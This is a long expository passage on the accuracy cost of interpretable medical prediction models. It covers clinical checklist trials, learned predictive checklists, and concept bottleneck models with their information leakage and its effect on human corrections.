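Improving diagnosis with a checklist is harder, because a doctor can look at every item and still misread it. The newest trial, *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands to read ten children's electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) either in their usual way or with a checklist of ten findings linked to a risk of sudden death. Paediatricians with the checklist recognised 72.5% of the dangerous tracings and 83.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 79.2% and 79.8% for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect gains of 15 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

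Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist can prevent omissions but cannot make up for a lack of expertise. For example, one of their items asks about a delta wave, a slurred start to the main spike of the heartbeat, and is of little use to someone who cannot recognise that pattern.

Other diagnostic checklists name diseases instead of signs. *Diagnostic Errors* (2022), a study of surgical trainees, found no significant difference between those who used such lists and those who did not. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer and colleagues (2021) gave 90 medical students computer-based cases. Some of the students received a list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one in only half of their cases. When the list included the right diagnosis, students who had it solved about three-quarters of the cases, compared with about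 half for students without a list. When the right diagnosis was missing, the list gave no advantage, and students who had it did slightly worse than those without one.

Older studies are more favourable. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), a systematic review, found four studies of checklists. Two Canadian studies in cardiology reported better accuracy, and a study in emergency departments concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting more possibilities. The fourth found that a symptom checklist made no difference to accuracy compared with usual care. In one of the Canadian studies, experts used the checklist to verify a diagnosis they had already made. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015) reports that this kind of checking reduces errors at every level of expertise. The Balearic paediatricians used their list during the first reading,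 and most of them were not heart specialists, so their results do not necessarily conflict with the older ones.

### A heart tool that doctors learned from without using

A diagnostic aid can also change what doctors pay attention to after they stop using it. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, came across this possibility when their trial of a prediction tool failed. The tool, the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, uses seven yes-or-no findings to estimate the probability of acute ischaemia, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. Two findings concern chest pain (whether the patient has it, and whether it is the main complaint), two concern history (a previous heart attack, and the use of nitroglycerin), and three concern the ECG. The probability is 19% for a patient who complains mainly of chest pain but has none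 of the other signs. With both items of history and the most serious ECG changes, it is 90%.

Doctors tend to overestimate risk when it is low. In *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, McNutt and Selker (1988) showed 86 physicians a case with a 19% risk according to the instrument, and the physicians' average estimate was 46%. Overestimates like this can fill a coronary care unit with patients who do not need it. Green and Mehr studied a 100-bed hospital serving a rural area, where family practice residents decided whether each patient with suspected ischaemia went to the unit or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In 1984 and 1985, the residents sent 90% to the unit.

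In November 1987, Green presented these figures at a departmental conference and described the instrument. The trial began the following July. For a year, residents received pocket cards with the instrument's probabilities one week and returned them the next. They sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to the unit in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. Adjusting for differences between patients gave an odds ratio of 1.046, where 1 would mean no effect. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.36 to 3.0, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

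The surprise was that both percentages were so far below 90%. Green and Mehr went back to the records for the six months before the trial and found that the change had already happened:

| Period | Patients | Sent to the coronary care unit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 – September 1985 | 108 | 90% |
| January – June 1988, after the conference | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 – June 1989, cards in alternate weeks | 89 | 54% |
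| July – December 1989, after the trial | 45 | 64% |

In the earliest period, the odds of going to the unit were 97 to 11, or about 8.8. In the first half of 1988, they were 28 to 22, or about 1.3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.14. Adjusting for age, sex and the instrument's score raised the ratio to 0.165.

During the trial year, the residents sent the unit 13 of the 15 patients who turned out to be having a heart attack, but fewer than half of the others. In the earliest period, at least 87% of patients without a heart attack had gone there. The residents had therefore not simply become reluctant to use the unit. Green and Mehr concluded that they were now as accurate as the instrument, whether or not they had the card. In interviews, residents could not recall the probabilities but could accurately list the seven factors, even months later. The instrument's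 developers had picked those factors from 57 candidates because they were the best predictors. Green and Mehr think learning them drew the residents' attention away from "pseudodiagnostic" cues, which seem informative but are not.

They also tried a rule that sends a patient to the unit if at least three of the seven factors are present, which a resident could apply without a card. The rule performed about as well as the full formula. This agrees with Dawes's finding that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them precisely.

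A change over time in one small hospital is weak evidence for this explanation. Green and Mehr have no data between September 1985 and January 1988, so the fall could have begun long before the conference. The residents had also changed in that time. Green and Mehr argue against a general trend by pointing out that the mix of patients stayed the same, that the hospital kept encouraging use of the unit, and that private doctors there still sent patients to it about as often as residents had in 1984 and 1985. The private doctors are the closest the study has to a control group, but the study did not assign doctors to groups, and the private doctors may have differed from residents in other ways.

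Even if the conference caused the change, the list of factors may not have been the reason. The residents also learned there that their department was overusing the unit, and later meetings often questioned unnecessary admissions. An editorial, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997), gives much of the credit to this small-group feedback. Criticism alone could have led the residents to demand stronger evidence, from signs they already knew, before using the unit. A trial that gave some residents only the criticism and others only the seven factors could separate the two explanations.

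### What carries over to a model

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) says that checklists help because they make tired and stressed people less dependent on memory. A sepsis model that takes lactate as an input uses the value every time, so evidence that a checklist helps people remember is not evidence that it would help the model. A language model may miss an entry in a long record, so a reminder could conceivably help it, but only an experiment on language models could establish that.

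Green and Mehr's explanation, if correct, is more relevant, because a model can also learn to rely on misleading cues. A list of sound predictors would exclude those cues, but also any useful signals missing from it. But the developers of the heart instrument chose its seven factors by testing candidates against data, and a list based only on expert opinion might not work as well.

### Learning a checklist from data

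A predictive checklist is a model, so researchers can measure its accuracy directly. Most predictive checklists in medicine come from panels of experts or from statisticians who fit an ordinary formula and round its weights. In *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021) instead use a computer to search for the checklist that makes the fewest mistakes on past patients.

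Each of *k* candidate items is either present (*x* = 1) or absent (*x* = 0) in a patient. The computer chooses a λ for each item, which is 1 if the item goes on the checklist and 0 if it does not. It also chooses the threshold *M*. The checklist predicts the disease if:

λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λₖ*x*ₖ ≥ *M*

The left-hand side counts the ticks. If the checklist has *N* items, this is an "*M*-of-*N*" rule, a relative of unit weighting with a cut-off added. The best checklist is the one that achieves:

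minimise missed cases + *W* × false alarms + *aN* + *bM*, subject to *N* = λ₁ + … + λₖ and 1 ≤ *M* ≤ *N*

*W* is the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed case. The numbers *a* and *b* are so small that they only break ties, first in favour of shorter checklists and then lower thresholds.

Suppose there are three candidate items and six past patients:

| Patient | Fever | Fast pulse | Confusion | Ill |
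|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Patients 1 and 6 have the same signs but only patient 1 was ill, so any checklist must get one of them wrong. Two checklists make no other mistake. "At least two of the three" catches everyone who was ill but raises a false alarm for patient 6. "Confusion" alone raises no false alarms but misses patient 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the tie-breaker selects confusion alone because it is shorter. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm (*W* = ½), the two-of-three rule is better because its penalty is ½, compared with 1 for confusion alone.

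With real data, nobody could compare the options one by one. A questionnaire with 20 questions and four possible cut-offs for each allows more than eight billion eight-item checklists. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the problem as an integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each patient gets a variable *z*, which is 1 if the checklist is wrong about them. For a patient who was ill, the program requires:

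*Bz* ≥ *M* − number of ticks

Here *B* is a large constant. If the patient has too few ticks, the right-hand side is positive, so *z* must be 1 and the program counts a mistake. Otherwise *z* can be 0. For a patient who was not ill, the right-hand side is the number of ticks − *M* + 1, which is positive when the patient has *M* or more ticks.

Standard software solves such problems by discarding whole groups of checklists once it proves that none of them beats the best one found so far. If it runs out of time, it reports how much better an undiscovered checklist could be. For a heart disease task, it found a checklist that misclassified 13.6% of the training cases, but it could not rule out one with an error rate as low as 6.2%.

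### How accurate the learned checklists are

Zhang and colleagues tested checklists of up to eight items on seven tasks. They compared the checklists with logistic regression, which gives each feature its own fitted weight, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Both models could use all the features. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be wrong half the time. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions on cases held out from training.

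| Task | Patients | Checklist | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD diagnosis | 594 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 9,766 | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 8,815 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| PTSD diagnosis by questionnaire | 873 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Death in hospital | 21,139 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
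| Death with kidney failure | 1,722 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The checklist was 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two unrestricted models at predicting deaths with kidney failure, and about four points less accurate on both deaths in hospital and PTSD. On PTSD, that meant nearly twice as many mistakes. The checklist was behind by a point or less on readmission and cardiogenic shock, and slightly ahead on the other two tasks. Its lead on heart disease means little, because the data covered only 303 patients and the checklist's error rate varied from 13.6% to 19.7% between test groups.

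The reasons for the losses seem to differ. For kidney failure, XGBoost also did much better than logistic regression, which suggests that combinations of features mattered. For deaths in hospital, logistic regression did best, although it only adds up features, as the checklist does. So the checklist's disadvantage there must come from its equal weights, its limit of eight items, or the software's failure to find the best checklist.

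These figures could overstate or understate the accuracy lost by using a checklist. The software was far from proving its checklists optimal on the larger tasks, so better ones may exist. But the unrestricted models also received each measurement only as a set of yes-or-no thresholds, and might have done better with the exact numbers. The choice of thresholds can greatly affect the error rate. When Zhang and colleagues split every measurement at its median, the ADHD checklist was wrong 17.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the software could choose among four cut-offs.

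The table also does not show how much accuracy is lost by using only features that experts sanction, because the software could choose any column in the data. One of its checklists for kidney patients included having spent at least 14.1 hours in intensive care. Experts can add their own requirements, such as a rule that a checklist with an item about coughing must also have one about fever. Comparing the best checklists with and without the rule then shows how much accuracy it sacrifices. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for fairness, requiring the kidney checklist to have similar error rates across groups defined by sex and race. On the training data, the largest gap in false alarm rates between groups fell from 24.3 to 13.9 points, while the overall false alarm rate rose from 43.9% to 52.2%. The requirement held much less well on new patients, where the largest gap was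 38.3 points.

### Checklists from time series and images

Someone has to turn a patient's record into yes-or-no items before the software can search for a checklist. Makhija and colleagues made the cut-offs part of the search in 2022, so the software could place them anywhere in a measurement's range. They tested the method on sepsis in intensive care, summarising each patient's hourly measurements by their average, their spread and the last value. The checklist found 40% of sepsis cases, compared with 12% when the cut-offs were fixed at the averages and 48% for a small neural network. But overall accuracy was 63.7% for the checklist and 65.0% for the network, while predicting "no sepsis" for everyone would have scored 62.8%. Because both models barely beat that baseline, the small difference between them is weak evidence of how much accuracy a checklist loses when good prediction is possible.

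*Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024), published by the same researchers two years later, uses neural networks to produce the items from time series, text or images. Training a network involves many small adjustments to its weights, each of which should slightly improve the answer. But an item is either ticked or not, so most small adjustments would leave the number of ticks unchanged and wouldn't show how to improve the answer. So during training, each network outputs the probability that its item is present, and the method calculates the probability of reaching the threshold. For example, if two items have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and the threshold is one tick, the probability of reaching it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. After training, the method converts each item's probability to a yes or no.

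On a task of predicting deaths in intensive care from hourly measurements, this checklist was right 77.6% of the time, and a comparable network without a checklist scored 76.1%. A version given all the features scored 80.0% but identified only 13% of the deaths, compared with 25% for the checklist. For recognising tumour cases in medical abstracts, the checklist scored 83.2% and the best unrestricted network 81.8%. On these tasks, the final step of counting ticks reduced accuracy little or not at all.

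A checklist of this kind may be hard for a doctor to check. The software created all 20 items on the checklist for deaths in intensive care. Even with ordinary hospital measurements, the method produced a sepsis checklist with an item stating that the standard deviation of troponin, a marker of heart damage, is at least zero. A standard deviation is never negative, so as printed the item is true of every patient for whom the hospital can calculate one. With images and time series, a doctor doesn't even have a named measurement to question, and Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a learned item can become unclear.

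## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model uses concepts chosen by people, unlike a checklist whose items the software creates. People label each training image with concepts from a fixed list, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The network learns to predict these concepts from an image, then bases its answer only on those predictions. A specialist can in principle check every concept between the image and the answer, but the concept scores often carry information that their names do not cover, and much of the model's accuracy can depend on that information.

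### From image to concepts to answer

Models of this kind existed by 2009 for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray, using ten clinical findings as concepts. The other was to identify which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

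The model has two parts. The concept predictor, *g*, turns the input *x* into one score per concept, and the label predictor, *f*, turns those scores into the answer *y*. In the bird model, *g* is a large image network, and *f* only adds up the scores, with a separate set of weights for each species. The training data include the true concepts *c* as well as the right answer, so training can penalise two kinds of error. Joint training adds them together for each example:

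task loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ × concept loss(*g*(*x*), *c*)

The concept loss is a sum over all the concepts, weighted by λ. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

The two parts can also be trained separately. Sequential training fits *g* to the concept labels alone, then trains *f* on the scores *g* produces. Independent training fits *g* the same way but trains *f* on the true concept labels, so *f* receives *g*'s imperfect scores only when the model is in use.

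A person can overrule any of the model's scores. Suppose the model has scored a bone spur as present, but a radiologist sees that it is a flaw in the image. She sets the score to "absent", and *f* recalculates the grade. Some models' scores have no fixed maximum or minimum, so Koh and colleagues set "absent" to the 5th percentile of that concept's usual scores and "present" to the 95th. When they simulated such corrections with the true labels, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

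### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues measured before any corrections. The X-ray errors are root mean squared errors (RMSE), in grades on a four-level scale.

| Model | Knee X-rays, RMSE | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
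| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two bottleneck models' error rates were more than six points higher. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on the concept labels but did not have to base its predictions on those concepts. Compared with that network, the error rate on the birds was 3.7 points higher with joint training and about eight points higher with the other methods.

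The X-ray result depends largely on the choice of target. Radiologists assign the grade by looking at the same findings that served as concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), a predictor given the radiologists' ten findings had an RMSE of only 0.16. The findings therefore contained nearly all the information needed to predict the grade, and most of the bottleneck model's error came from errors in predicting the findings from the image. The same ten findings might be much less adequate for another target, such as the severity of knee pain.

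It is still unclear how much the bottleneck lowers accuracy in later bird models, partly because they use different image networks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports 77.4% accuracy for an ordinary network, 77.6% for a joint bottleneck, and 77.5% for a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Models without joint training tend to do worse. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 69.9% for a standard sequential model. Its own sequential model, which ranks the concepts by usefulness, scored 72.1% with 16 concepts and 73.8% with all 112.

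A bottleneck can also make a model more useful when people know the complete rule. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check images of completed Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. The concept model handled 80% of the boards itself, compared with under 3% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network was so rarely confident probably because it had to learn the whole rule from 1,000 boards.

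### How a score of 0.83 can carry a hidden message

Suppose two knees both have a bone spur, but one has mild arthritis and the other severe. One detector might give both knees a score of 0.99 for "bone spur". Another might give the mild case 0.99 and the severe one 0.83. Both scores count as "yes", so the detectors have the same measured accuracy, and a doctor who reads "bone spur: present" sees nothing wrong. Yet *f* can learn that 0.83 means severe arthritis. This is called leakage, because the score carries information about the arthritis beyond whether a bone spur is present.

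Joint training rewards this leakage. With the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, the loss is −ln *p* when a concept is present and its score is *p*. Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.83 raises the concept loss by about 0.18, or 0.0018 after weighting by a λ of 0.01. If the hidden signal lets *f* raise the probability of the right grade from 0.5 to 0.6, the task loss falls by 0.18, a hundred times the weighted increase in concept loss.

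Sequential training does not reward *g* for leaking information, but some can still leak. A detector may be more confident about large spurs, which tend to accompany severe disease, and *f* can learn to use that confidence. Under independent training, *f* is trained only on true yes-or-no labels, so it cannot learn a special meaning for a value like 0.83.

Margeloiu and colleagues tested this by giving the X-ray model only one concept at a time. For one of the ten findings, the radiologists' true label predicted the grade with an RMSE of 0.80. Models with the same single concept had an RMSE of 0.79 after independent training, 0.75 after sequential training and 0.44 after joint training. The joint model with all ten concepts had an RMSE of 0.42, so a single number contained nearly all the information the ten-concept model used to predict the grade. Joint training with each of the other nine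 findings alone gave errors between 0.45 and 0.50.

### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true findings allow at most 80% accuracy and the model achieves 88%, eight points must have come from something else. Nobody knows this limit for a real task, so researchers estimate it by training a predictor on the true concepts. They also have to decide which concept labels count as true, and on the bird photographs that choice changes the result completely.

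The original labels record what one paid online worker saw in each photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (CUB is the bird dataset), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several predictors on those labels, and the best named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Concept bottleneck models usually score more than 70%, which suggests over 30 points of leakage when measured against the original labels. Koh and colleagues had replaced those labels with a majority vote for each species, so every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in photographs that hide them. With the replacement labels, each species has a unique list of attributes, so a lookup table can name every bird and the formula gives zero leakage for the same models.

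Neither figure is right. The workers made mistakes, and a photograph may show more than a yes-or-no label records, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. The majority-vote labels agree with what the workers saw for only about 82% of the attributes. A detector that reported only visible attributes would match those labels about 82% of the time, but published models match them about 95% of the time. To do that, a detector has to predict attributes that are out of sight, such as the colour of hidden legs, which it can do by recognising the species first.

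Saralajew and colleagues then restricted how much of the image each detector could use. A simple classifier could recover the species from the concept scores 72% of the time when each score could depend on the whole image, but only 43% of the time when each score could use just one small patch. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, so the patches probably excluded some legitimate evidence too. These models had learned from the concept labels alone, so a detector can use the whole bird to judge its beak even without joint training. Adding joint training to the patch model raised species accuracy to 55% but reduced concept accuracy to 71%.

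A concept's score can also be nearly irrelevant to the model's answer. When the researchers blurred the body part that a concept described, a concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted species still changed in 19% of these cases, and someone watching the scores would have had little idea why.

Two other measures use mutual information, *I*(*a*; *b*), which is the amount that knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. Total uncertainty about *y* is written *H*(*y*). With *c* for a true concept and *ĉ* for the model's score, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives them as:

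concept-to-task leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

leakage between concepts = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)] / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ) × *H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)))

One measure of leakage is how much more information a concept's score contains about the answer than the true concept would. Another is how much more information two scores contain about each other than the true concepts do. For example, the score for "bone spur" may also reflect the width of the joint space.

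Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both for models that sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. Because the researchers made the robots themselves, they knew every true concept.

| Model | Concept-to-task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
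| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A value of 0.052 means each concept score carried, on average, extra information worth about 5% of the total uncertainty about the robot's type. The values come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The energy-based model shows a weakness of the measure. The model's leakage is almost zero because it predicts the type directly from the image, without using its concept scores, until someone corrects a concept.

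### Preventing leakage when the list is incomplete

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to *f*, so that 0.83 and 0.99 both become "yes". Rounding cannot help if the pattern of answers across many concepts reveals the species. Saralajew and colleagues tested rounding on a concept embedding model. When the model had learned from the workers' labels for each photograph, the accuracy recoverable from its scores fell from 52% to 39% after rounding. When it had learned from the majority-vote labels, rounding made almost no difference.

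Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty during training. Each concept has a fixed target score, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the model's score and the target. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small deviations hard to detect. Two knees with bone spurs should then get nearly the same score, whatever their grade.

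They tested these remedies with deliberately incomplete concept lists. In the Shapes3D task, models had to name the shape of an object in a computer-generated image, and the concepts covered its colour and size. In the other tasks, models had to recognise everyday objects, birds and animals using only some of the available attributes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The yes-or-no column gives results for two different models.

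| Task | Ordinary network | Joint bottleneck | Yes-or-no concepts | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 / 29.7 | 30.1 |
| Everyday objects | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.9 / 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 / 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.9 / 91.8 | 88.7 |

The first row shows leakage most clearly. An object's colour and size reveal little about its shape, yet the joint bottleneck classified every shape correctly. With either remedy, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing among four shapes.

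The researchers also measured how much the models' scores revealed about the attributes missing from the list. For everyday objects, the joint bottleneck's scores removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about those attributes, and the strong penalty reduced this only to 17.6%. On Shapes3D, it fell from 18.1% to zero. The everyday-objects model kept most of its accuracy while still leaking nearly as much information, so the smaller losses in the other rows don't show how much accuracy a strict bottleneck would lose.

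Independent training similarly lowers accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird models trained with only 22 attributes. An independently trained model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model with the same attributes plus a channel for unnamed information.

### The dispute over benign leakage

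Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual design does not contain a bottleneck. Training requires each score to carry enough information to recover its concept, but allows it to carry other information too. In the extreme case, one score could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. Their penalty lowers accuracy, but they don't see this as a drawback because it shows that the predictions depend less on information outside the concepts.

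Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept scores leak information but denies that this is always a defect. Real concept lists are almost never complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and a model confined to an incomplete list must lose accuracy. If people will not use an inaccurate model, the only practical choice is to let the missing information through and control where it goes.

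He calls leakage benign when two conditions hold. The model must retain all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack (sufficiency), and its information about each named concept must sit in the part that a person's correction changes (localisation). To encourage both, he adds a third training loss, which is the task loss calculated with every named concept set to its true value. Encoding information about bone spurs in an unnamed channel does little to reduce this loss, because the model receives the true value anyway.

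His main example is the bird model with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed numbers. It was 26 points more accurate than the independent model, recognised the named attributes almost as well (average AUROC 0.937 versus 0.939), and benefited more from corrections. He also compared the five largest weights each model used to identify a species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two independent models shared with each other. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

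This makes it hard to argue that leakage always ruins a model's use of its concepts. But the overlap covers only the largest weights, and 500 small contributions can add up. The additional 26 points of accuracy had to come from the unnamed numbers, so for many birds a list of named attributes would leave out what decided the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an independent model cannot fully explain the species from an incomplete list either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This fairly defends the model's usefulness, but a reviewer who has to confirm that a decision rests only on accepted criteria needs more. For that reviewer, an independent model with 22 attributes has the advantage that even its mistakes are based on the listed attributes.

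### What leakage does to human corrections

Both sides agree that corrections are an important test, since being able to correct concepts is a main reason for having the bottleneck. Leakage can interfere because a correction overwrites the whole score. If 0.83 means "spur, and severe arthritis", a radiologist who confirms the spur by setting the score to "present" erases the information about arthritis. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its errors, and that models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most.

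To isolate the effect of losing the extra information, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of a model's concept scores to yes or no and put it back. This left the model's answer on each concept unchanged. In a robot model whose concept labels came from software, the rounding reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the robots involved, while supplying the true labels reduced it by 14.7. Most of the loss therefore came from erasing the extra information.

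The same study found this problem in a dataset of skin lesion images in which clinicians had labelled seven signs. A model trained on the clinicians' labels detected melanoma with 69.0% accuracy before corrections and 83.8% after a person had corrected every sign. A model with automatically labelled concepts started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% when a person could correct up to two of them, and ended at 68.8%. The two models were almost equally accurate before corrections, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The drop was larger in the bird dataset, where correcting every concept reduced the automatically labelled model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this result comes from a single run on 25 species.

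Good labels are not enough if an important concept is missing. Complete corrections raised the standard robot model from 84.5% to 92.0% when it had the right list of body parts, above the ordinary network's 88%. The corrected model reached only 85.7% when the list left out several kinds of foot. Three other designs that let extra information through did not beat the ordinary network either. One of them did encode the missing foot shapes, but its label predictor had not been trained on those feet and made little use of the information.

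Experts also make mistakes. With the right list, a simulated expert who judged 80% of the concepts correctly raised the standard model's accuracy to 88.6% when limited to one correction per robot. With no limit, accuracy was only 86.0%.

A plausible expert rule can also do harm that is hard to see. The researchers imposed a false rule that having knees could never count against one of the robot types. The rule made the model more accurate before corrections, because the model's knee detector was no better than chance and the rule removed that noise. But knees were also what people most often needed to correct. Complete corrections raised accuracy by one or two points with the rule, compared with about eight without it.

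The most direct reply to the defence of leakage is *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored. It proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within any margin, however small. Suppose a detector tends to miss spurs in one type of knee, and the unnamed channel has learned to compensate by raising the grade for those knees. If a radiologist adds the missing spur and the channel stays the same, the model counts the spur twice.

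People rarely correct every concept, so the researchers also measured how the models did after each correction. They trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes one by one, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, the models were slightly better on average after all 50 corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average loss rose above its starting level at some point. Adding another loss term, which penalises any correction that worsens the prediction, reduced this to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

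The 91.2% figure counts any increase, however small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss alone, the average of the largest increases was 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm from complete corrections in models trained with neither extra loss. The new loss reduced that average to 0.0004. So training can make a leaky model respond much better to corrections, but it did not guarantee that every correction would help. Harm was also greater when the listed concepts explained less of the answer, which is the situation leakage is supposed to remedy.

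### Language models built on named concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software built on language models already has the form of a concept bottleneck. A developer writes a fixed set of questions, the model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an automated agent may take its next step. If the rule uses only yes-or-no answers, extra information cannot leak through the exact value of a score such as 0.83. But the model may still base an answer on something other than what the question is about, as the bird detectors did.

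*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that has concepts built into the language model itself. Just before the model outputs each word, a layer expresses the model's internal state as a sum of named concepts and an unnamed remainder. Each possible word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so a user can see which concepts favoured a word and strengthen or suppress a concept.

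To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, the researchers trained models with and without it across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, by roughly the same amount at all scales. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them relative to the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison is less informative about the concept layer, because the models also differed in their training data and design.

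These results do not measure how much accuracy a language model would lose if it were restricted to expert rules. Software extracted the model's 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, so people can read them, but no field's experts chose them as grounds for a judgment. The unnamed remainder also supplies whatever the named concepts leave out, which is the role Espinosa Zarlenga gives to benign leakage. Without the remainder, the model could lose much more accuracy, as the bird models with 22 attributes did.

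## How to calculate what the constraint costs

Confining a bird model to 22 named attributes made it 26 points less accurate, but a bottleneck of ten clinical findings did not make the knee X-ray model any worse. Results can differ this much because the constraint has two opposing effects. The accepted features may leave out information about the outcome, which increases errors. But a restricted model has less to learn from its training data, which reduces errors. The capability lost is the error added by the missing information minus the error avoided by having less to learn.

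### Information lost

Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* everything in a patient's record, and *C* the accepted features, which anyone can read or calculate from *X*. Suppose a model predicts the probability of each outcome, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 100% that comes true has a loss of 0 bits, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. The lowest average loss that any model could achieve using only *C* is *H*(*Y*|*C*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *C*. With the whole record, the lowest possible loss is *H*(*Y*|*X*). The difference is the information lost:

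*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

This is how much the rest of the record would add for someone who already knew the accepted features. Collecting more training data does not reduce it, and it cannot be negative, because anyone who has *X* also has *C*.

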